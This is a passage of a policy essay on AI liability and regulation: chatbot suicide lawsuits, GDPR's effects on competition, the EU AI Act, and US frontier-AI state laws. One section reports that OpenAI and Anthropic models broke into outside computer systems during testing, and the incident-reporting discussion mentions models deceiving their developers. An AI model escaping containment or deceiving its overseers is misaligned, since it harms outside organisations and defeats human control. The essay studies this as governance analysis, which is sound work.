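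SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers "companion" chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and meet users' social needs. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, so the law relies partly on lawsuits to enforce rules set in advance. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers.

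OpenAI has continued to face allegations since it introduced new safeguards in 2025. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that it did not alert them or the authorities. No court has tested that account. If it is accurate, the safeguards had a serious gap.

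*Garcia* settled on undisclosed terms. The defendants settled four other families' cases at the same time, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). *Raine* has moved more slowly. In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was in place to manage them together. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. Joining the cases avoids repeated work and contradictory rulings, but it makes the first family wait for the others. The group has since grown to 19, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and lawyers expect it to take in new suits filed in October 2026.

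### Product, speech and causation

American courts generally hold the maker of a defective product strictly liable for injuries, while someone who provides a service or publishes ideas is usually liable only for negligence, if at all. A chatbot maker's liability therefore depends largely on whether the chatbot is a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the product claims in *Garcia* to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. Under that distinction, a product claim could cover the failure to check users' ages, for instance, but would not cover a character's views on death.

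Goldman, a law professor, calls this distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is fair when the alleged defect is a tendency to flatter users, which results from design choices but reaches users only through the chatbot's words. It is weaker against claims about age checks, alerts to parents or a memory that stores intimate details, because a company could change these without a court deciding what the chatbot may say. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes how plaintiffs now present harmful outputs as faults in a system's architecture, and the suits joined with *Raine* list persistent memory and human-like mannerisms among the defects.

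The companies also invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, including many damages awards. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, objects that she analysed the question only briefly, although the First Amendment had defeated similar claims against other media for decades. MLex reported that she expected Character.AI to raise the question again with evidence, but the case settled first, so the question remains open. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing, in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT is not a product.

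Families must also show that the chatbot caused the death. California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not be the only cause. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and said he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of service. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work. Both sides have an unusually full record in the chat logs, but neither can tell from it what he would have done without the conversations.

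Learning whether chatbots raise the overall number of suicides is even harder. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. Some of them would have been in danger anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped others. Courts examine one death at a time, so even a long series of verdicts would not show the overall effect.

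State governments can avoid part of this problem by suing companies for misleading the public, which does not require proving that a product caused a particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety.

### What lawsuits bring out, and what they can collect

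Lawsuits can force companies to reveal information that no regulator has asked for. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed an account linked to the attacker in June 2025 for violent content, but judged that the danger was not imminent and credible enough to report to the police. OpenAI wanted to keep the ChatGPT conversations sealed, but on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of them made public, apart from a name and any practical instructions for making weapons (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). Settlements can prevent such disclosure. The families in *Garcia* avoided a trial by settling, but other parents and developers will not see the evidence a trial would have produced.

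Courts can also order changes to a product. After a New Mexico jury found against Meta over harm to children on its social media platforms, a judge added more than $500 million to the jury's $375 million and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users. Meta is appealing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). An order like this works much like a regulation, but it binds only one company and comes after the harm.

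Collecting money from a smaller company is less certain. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 while still facing private lawsuits, state suits and investigations. Legal trouble was one cause of the bankruptcy. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of computing and staff costs, and that it estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

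A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, offering $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the technology. The $44.7 million total is less than the lowest figure for the liabilities. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so claimants would generally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company. CNA reports that state attorneys general have opposed the sale of user data, including children's chat records. A judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

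This is the judgment-proof problem on a modest scale. The families in *Garcia* were better placed to recover damages because they had also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024. Later claimants who can sue only the bankrupt company may recover little. The threat of such suits also did little to restrain the founders' early decisions if they expected to sell or leave before anyone sued.

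### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, addressed the judgment-proof problem at its largest scale in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI systems. Courts would also award punitive damages, even without malice or recklessness, when a system did limited harm in a way that revealed a risk of something much worse. These damages would charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked, since nobody could collect after the catastrophe happened.

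The punitive damages D would be roughly

D = U / p

where U is the expected harm from the uninsurable catastrophe and p is the chance that the system causes a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, so U is $1 billion. If the chance of a revealing smaller accident is 5%, a court should award $20 billion after one. The developer would then expect to pay 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion, which matches the risk it created. It would have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk before release.

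The award depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If a jury put it at 1 in a million, the award would fall to $200 million. Developers would dispute that estimate in every case, and juries have no record of past catastrophes to guide them. But regulators deciding whether to approve a model would face the same uncertainty, and a court would at least have an accident to examine.

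Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. If the smaller accident did $100 million of harm, the award would be limited to about $900 million. The developer's expected payment would then be $45 million, less than a twentieth of what the formula requires. The Court had earlier allowed punitive awards to give some weight to harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil an argument. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing defendants for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

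Weil's proposal also works only if a smaller accident happens first. An AI system that helped a novice build a weapon might fail in minor ways beforehand, giving courts a chance to act, but a system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give them no earlier failure to act on.

### Insurance, and a European retreat

Few developers could pay $20 billion, so Weil would also require them to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their systems might do. Insurers would have their own money at stake and could demand safety measures before covering a model. A developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model, so private insurers would have much of the power of an authority that licenses models before release.

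Insurers, however, have been seeking to limit their cover for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could survive a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from the same AI fault. As in nuclear power, private insurers would probably cap their cover far below the cost of a catastrophe, so any compulsory scheme would need governments or a shared industry pool to cover the rest.

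The European Commission has also dropped an attempt to make AI lawsuits easier. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans still gain from a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so a chatbot user in Europe will not have to prove that a chatbot is one, a question American courts have been considering since 2024. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm and helps claimants obtain evidence, but it does not require anyone to carry insurance.

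### What liability does to newcomers

Liability lets new companies enter a market without waiting for approval. Character.AI released its app within a year of its founding, whereas NuScale waited about six years for certification of its first reactor design. If chatbots had needed approval, Google would have been better placed than Character.AI to obtain it.

Once companies are in the market, liability burdens small ones more than large ones. A large developer can keep lawyers on staff, spread a settlement over huge revenues and survive without insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. A start-up that cannot buy cover may lose business customers who insist on it, even if nobody sues.

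Claims against the suppliers of models could concentrate the industry further. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component in Character.AI's app. Suing a richer company eases the judgment-proof problem, and Google has more influence over safety than a small customer does. But Goldman warns that model-makers might respond by refusing to let outside developers build on their models, which would leave more of the market to a few large firms. Courts could reduce that risk by holding suppliers liable only for faults they could have found or prevented, though people harmed by other faults would then have no claim against the supplier.

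### Harms within a court's reach

The suicide cases have features that many other AI harms lack. Chat logs connect the product to an identifiable person. Google and OpenAI can pay what a court would normally award, although money cannot make up for a death. Millions of people use the same design, so a safeguard that follows one lawsuit can protect others, although the first deaths came before the safeguards.

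Responsibility is less clear when a user harms someone else. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI, in the Tumbler Ridge suits, denies having a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a credible threat. OpenAI has logs of what the attacker asked, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may leave no such record.

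Other harms are spread too thinly for individuals to sue over. The states' complaints include damage to users' critical thinking, which no single user could easily prove or value in money. Iowa has also brought a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Public officials can sometimes act earlier than injured people, but they still need a law that the company has broken and a court that can enforce the judgment. A failure that killed a large part of the population might leave no solvent defendant or working court, so any rule meant to prevent it would have to apply before release.

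## European privacy and AI law: what compliance does to competition

American lawmakers left chatbots to the courts, but the European Union wrote rules for AI in advance. Critics often object that large companies can comply with such rules more easily than small ones. The best measurements of that effect come from Europe's earlier privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It governs how organisations use personal data about people in the EU. Organisations need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and may collect no more than their purpose requires, but they do not need approval before they start. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

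### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on other companies to sell advertising, count visitors or host video. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly and often passes on an identifier, so researchers can see from outside which suppliers a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) did this for more than 27,000 popular websites in *Privacy & market concentration*. They used a French internet connection so that sites would treat them as Europeans, and scanned the sites once just before the deadline and 13 times afterwards.

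| | Just before the deadline | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration index, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration index, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index stays the same if every supplier loses the same proportion of its customers, so the 17% rise in the first week means that websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%. Both companies also lost customers (Facebook went from 49.8% of the sites to 45.0%), but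 their share of the shrinking market grew.

By the end of the year the overall effect had disappeared. Advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most, still had 6% fewer suppliers per site and was 6% more concentrated. Growth in the whole market may be one reason for the recovery. Weak enforcement may be another, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. If websites went back to their old suppliers because they no longer expected a fine, part of the recovery in competition came from weaker privacy protection.

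The study has only one scan from before the deadline. It also has no comparison group, because the GDPR changed how sites outside Europe behaved too. The sudden drop in the first few days is therefore much better evidence than the slow recovery. Johnson and colleagues also had no price data, so they cannot tell whether websites paid more. But *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

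### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives a much larger estimate, based on 4.1 million apps tracked in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so their loss mattered little. The fall in new apps could matter more. Apps launched after the GDPR attracted 45% less usage, relative to the size of the market, than earlier generations had. That drop is almost as large as the drop in the number of new apps, which suggests that developers could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed. If so, the law prevented successful apps as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third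 of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

Google removed many of these apps itself, according to a 2022 response from the University of Oxford. In December 2017, Google announced that developers would have to keep their apps compatible with newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way.

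This objection is strong against the figure for departures but weaker against the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. But launches in both stores had started to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing. Comparing developers by location does not help separate these explanations, because 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year around the GDPR, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside Europe.

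The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers that the same researchers ran in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the business. It is still strong evidence that the GDPR had some effect on newcomers, although it cannot confirm that the law halved the number of new apps.

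### Why customers may prefer a large supplier

Fixed costs explain part of the pattern. The German developers mentioned legal advice and data protection officers, and 85% complained of administrative burdens.

Privacy law can also favor large companies by making their customers cautious. A website can get into legal trouble over what its suppliers do with visitors' data, but it cannot inspect a dozen suppliers, so choosing a well-known one may feel safer. Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably used personal data and by only 6% among the others, which fits this explanation. The increase was similar whether or not a site used a tool for requesting consent, so website owners, rather than visitors, seem to have made the choice. Websites may also have chosen Google because its services were more profitable, and Johnson and colleagues cannot fully separate that motive from legal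 caution.

Exempting small suppliers from a rule lowers their costs but doesn't reassure nervous customers. It could even make customers more nervous if they come to see exempt firms as riskier. A cheap, credible audit might help small suppliers more than an exemption would.

The GDPR also put more pressure on companies that earn little of their revenue in Europe, because fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. A company with $1 billion in worldwide revenue, 5% of it from Europe, faces a maximum fine of $40 million, or 80% of its European revenue. For a company of the same size that earns everything in Europe, the maximum is 4%. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small European audience cut about twice as many suppliers as sites with a mostly European one. A fine based on worldwide revenue is hard for a large company to ignore, but it also gives foreign companies a reason to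 stay out of Europe.

None of these studies estimates the value of privacy. A week after the deadline, the average website sent data to two fewer companies. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of that decline had begun earlier. The economic loss is also hard to measure. Goldberg points out in *Balancing Act* that a website that records fewer visits after a privacy law may have lost visitors, or may only have stopped tracking some of them, which was the purpose of the law.

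### A law that needed a second idea

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The draft was meant to anticipate the technology, but it classified AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add those rules during the negotiations, and the Act became law in August 2024.

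| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Harmful manipulation, unfair scoring of people | Prohibited | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, education | Risk management, records, human oversight, assessment before sale | August 2026, postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | AI safety components in lifts | Similar duties | August 2027, postponed to August 2028 |
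| Uses that could deceive people | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling | August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models | The same, plus testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | August 2025 |

The law adds no requirements for most other AI systems, such as spam filters. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many different machines. Such a model may be dangerous before anyone knows how it will be used.

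The Act requires much less permission than American drug law. The maker of a high-risk system has to assess it before sale, but for most uses the maker may do the assessment itself. The developer of a general-purpose model can release it without approval, and the Commission has to act if it wants to stop the release.

### Who has to do the most

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations C as

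C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 200 billion parameters it would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter duties.

Computing power is easy to measure before release, when little is known about what a model can do, but it is only a rough guide to danger. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. Most start-ups fall below that, but as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with less computing power, so some dangerous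 models may fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

Several provisions of the AI Act protect smaller firms, which get priority access to regulatory sandboxes and can use simpler documentation for high-risk systems. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Developers of free, open-weight models can skip most of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

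The relief is less generous for fines. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €50 million. For most other breaches, the Act caps a small firm's fine at the percentage or the fixed sum, whichever is lower. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to face the maximum, but its investors and insurers may still worry about it.

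In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and includes a safety and security chapter for developers whose models pose systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A code is easier to update than a law. But the experts held separate workshops with model developers, and such privileged access can favour incumbents.

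### What the Commission can do now

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely partly on warnings from a panel of independent scientists during that year. It also depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

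On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The detailed procedures, in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), go surprisingly far:

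- Evaluators can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for at least as much access as the company's own employees have.
- The Commission can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
- When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the company, or with another developer, in at least the previous 12 months.
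- In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

This access is close to what an embedded evaluator would have, but it lasts only as long as an evaluation. Blocking a model in an emergency is also a considerable power for a body that answers to politicians as well as to the law. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, but a ruling may take years, and a model can be out of date within months.

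### Postponing the high-risk rules

While these powers were coming into force, the EU was postponing other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would delay the duties for high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the later dates in the table above.

The best argument for delay was that the standards bodies were running late. The Act relies on technical standards to define adequate risk management and human oversight. Without them, a large company can pay lawyers to work out what the law probably means, but a small one has to guess. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and they also argued that the rules would hold Europe back against America and China.

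Consumer and civil rights groups replied that employers and banks were already using these systems to make decisions about people, who would now wait longer for protection. The delay also penalised companies that had prepared on time. Ahern (2025) notes in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* that unclear rules, like excessive ones, make it more expensive to enter a market.

The delay may also help incumbents through grandfathering. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 gives companies another 16 months to release products that qualify for this exemption, which a newcomer launching in 2028 cannot get. Legislators could have delayed the duties and still set a deadline for existing products, as they did for general-purpose models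 on the market before August 2025, which must comply by August 2027.

### Does the law cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Commission's first major test concerns models that caused harm before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December, although these could slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is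 assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover these incidents at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as an example.

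The Act's wording partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not obviously describe an accident. However, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of that risk assessment. The exemption is also weaker for any test involving a model that was already on sale.

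Under the official's interpretation, the Act would apply to testing only after a model had escaped, even though the Act is meant to prevent harm and developers know least about a model while they are testing it. Treating poor containment as a breach in itself would fit the Act's purpose better, but it would also bring much of a company's internal research under supervision, which legislators had tried to avoid. The EU's courts will probably have to decide. An investigation may also cause trouble with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

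### Too early to see an effect on competition

The AI Act's effect on market structure cannot yet be measured reliably. The high-risk duties, which would affect the largest number of small companies, have not taken effect, and the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. Any change in market structure during those months could easily have come from a new model or a fall in prices rather than from the Act.

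The market was also concentrated before the Act applied. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European AI policy experts in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Of those who answered the question, 55% named concentration of power as a major risk to democratic societies, more than chose any other risk. The panel was small and included almost no one from industry. The Decoder claims that Europe has no frontier AI companies of its own. If so, the strictest duties fall mainly on foreign firms that already lead the market.

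The GDPR studies are a reason to watch the businesses that buy AI as well as the companies that develop it. A firm that builds recruitment software on someone else's model will need information from the developer to meet its own duties. If such firms choose large American suppliers because those suppliers have signed the Code of Practice and employ compliance teams, smaller developers could lose customers even where the Act exempts them.

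## American state laws on frontier AI: size thresholds and audits

Californian legislators first tried to regulate frontier AI by model size, much as the EU does. After a veto, legislators in California, New York and Illinois put the main duties on large companies instead. That spared start-ups most of the work, but it also exempted any small developer with a dangerous model from those duties.

The legislators had no disaster to respond to, so the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) relies on demonstrations, such as an MIT class exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. *SB 53* also describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's dilemma.

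### SB 1047: duties tied to the model

In August 2024, the California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

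Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. Developers would have made that judgement without needing official approval, but the state's attorney general could have challenged it in court.

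The attorney general could also have sought damages. A violation that did harm or created an imminent threat would have carried a further penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. Two clauses addressed the judgment-proof problem. Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability onto customers, and a court could have made affiliated companies pay if they had structured themselves to avoid liability.

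Start-ups feared compliance costs and lawsuits. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi replied that the bill barely affected anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model. That answers the worry about direct costs, but many start-ups build on open-weight models from larger companies and would have suffered if those companies had stopped releasing them.

Developers of open-weight models had a stronger complaint, because they cannot control what other people do with a published model. An early version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The final bill limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. It also treated anyone who fine-tuned a model as the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used enough computing power and cost more than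 $10 million. For cheaper modifications, the original developer still had to take reasonable care, and nobody had a reliable way to stop people from removing safeguards from published weights. The bill might therefore have prevented some open releases, and whether that counts against it depends on how dangerous those models would have been.

Most safety advocates supported SB 1047, though some regretted the amendments that had weakened it. Legislators had made reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence cases, the required standard and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division within the state government.

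Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether people were using a system for anything risky. The law he signed a year later addressed neither objection. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its main duties on fewer companies.

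### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no safety standard. It also has no ban on unsafe releases, no shutdown duty and no special liability for harm.

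Earlier drafts were stricter. Legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They had added the $100 million threshold in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

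New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change before taking effect. The Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act uses California's revenue test. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

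Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
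| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| What they must publish | Safety protocol and audit report, both redacted | Safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Same as SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Same as SB 53, plus a redacted audit report |
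| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same as RAISE |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as RAISE |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | Every year |
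| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who manage safety risks, with a right to sue over retaliation | None | Employees who manage safety risks, with no new right to sue |

None of the three laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. Large developers must register with New York and Illinois, but they only file details such as addresses and owners, and no one evaluates the model. California and Illinois also bar local governments from making their own rules on the subject, so no city there could do what Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977, when it passed its own rules on recombinant DNA research.

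The reporting rules would also miss many warnings. An incident generally counts only if someone has been injured, a catastrophe has occurred, or a model has deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 would probably not have counted unless the models had also deceived their developers. SB 1047 would have covered unrequested behaviour by a model, or a critical failure of controls, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That would have been more useful, because a harmless failure can be a warning, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was.

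Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. That may well be right, but a law that formalised existing practices required little new of the companies that knew most about the subject.

### Two developers with the same model

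Suppose two companies train identical models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each. Each company would spend about $280 million, on the assumptions used earlier for the EU's threshold. One company had revenue of $400 million last year and the other had $600 million.

SB 1047 would have required both developers to have a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly audit. Either could have faced a penalty of up to $28 million, plus damages, for a first violation that caused harm.

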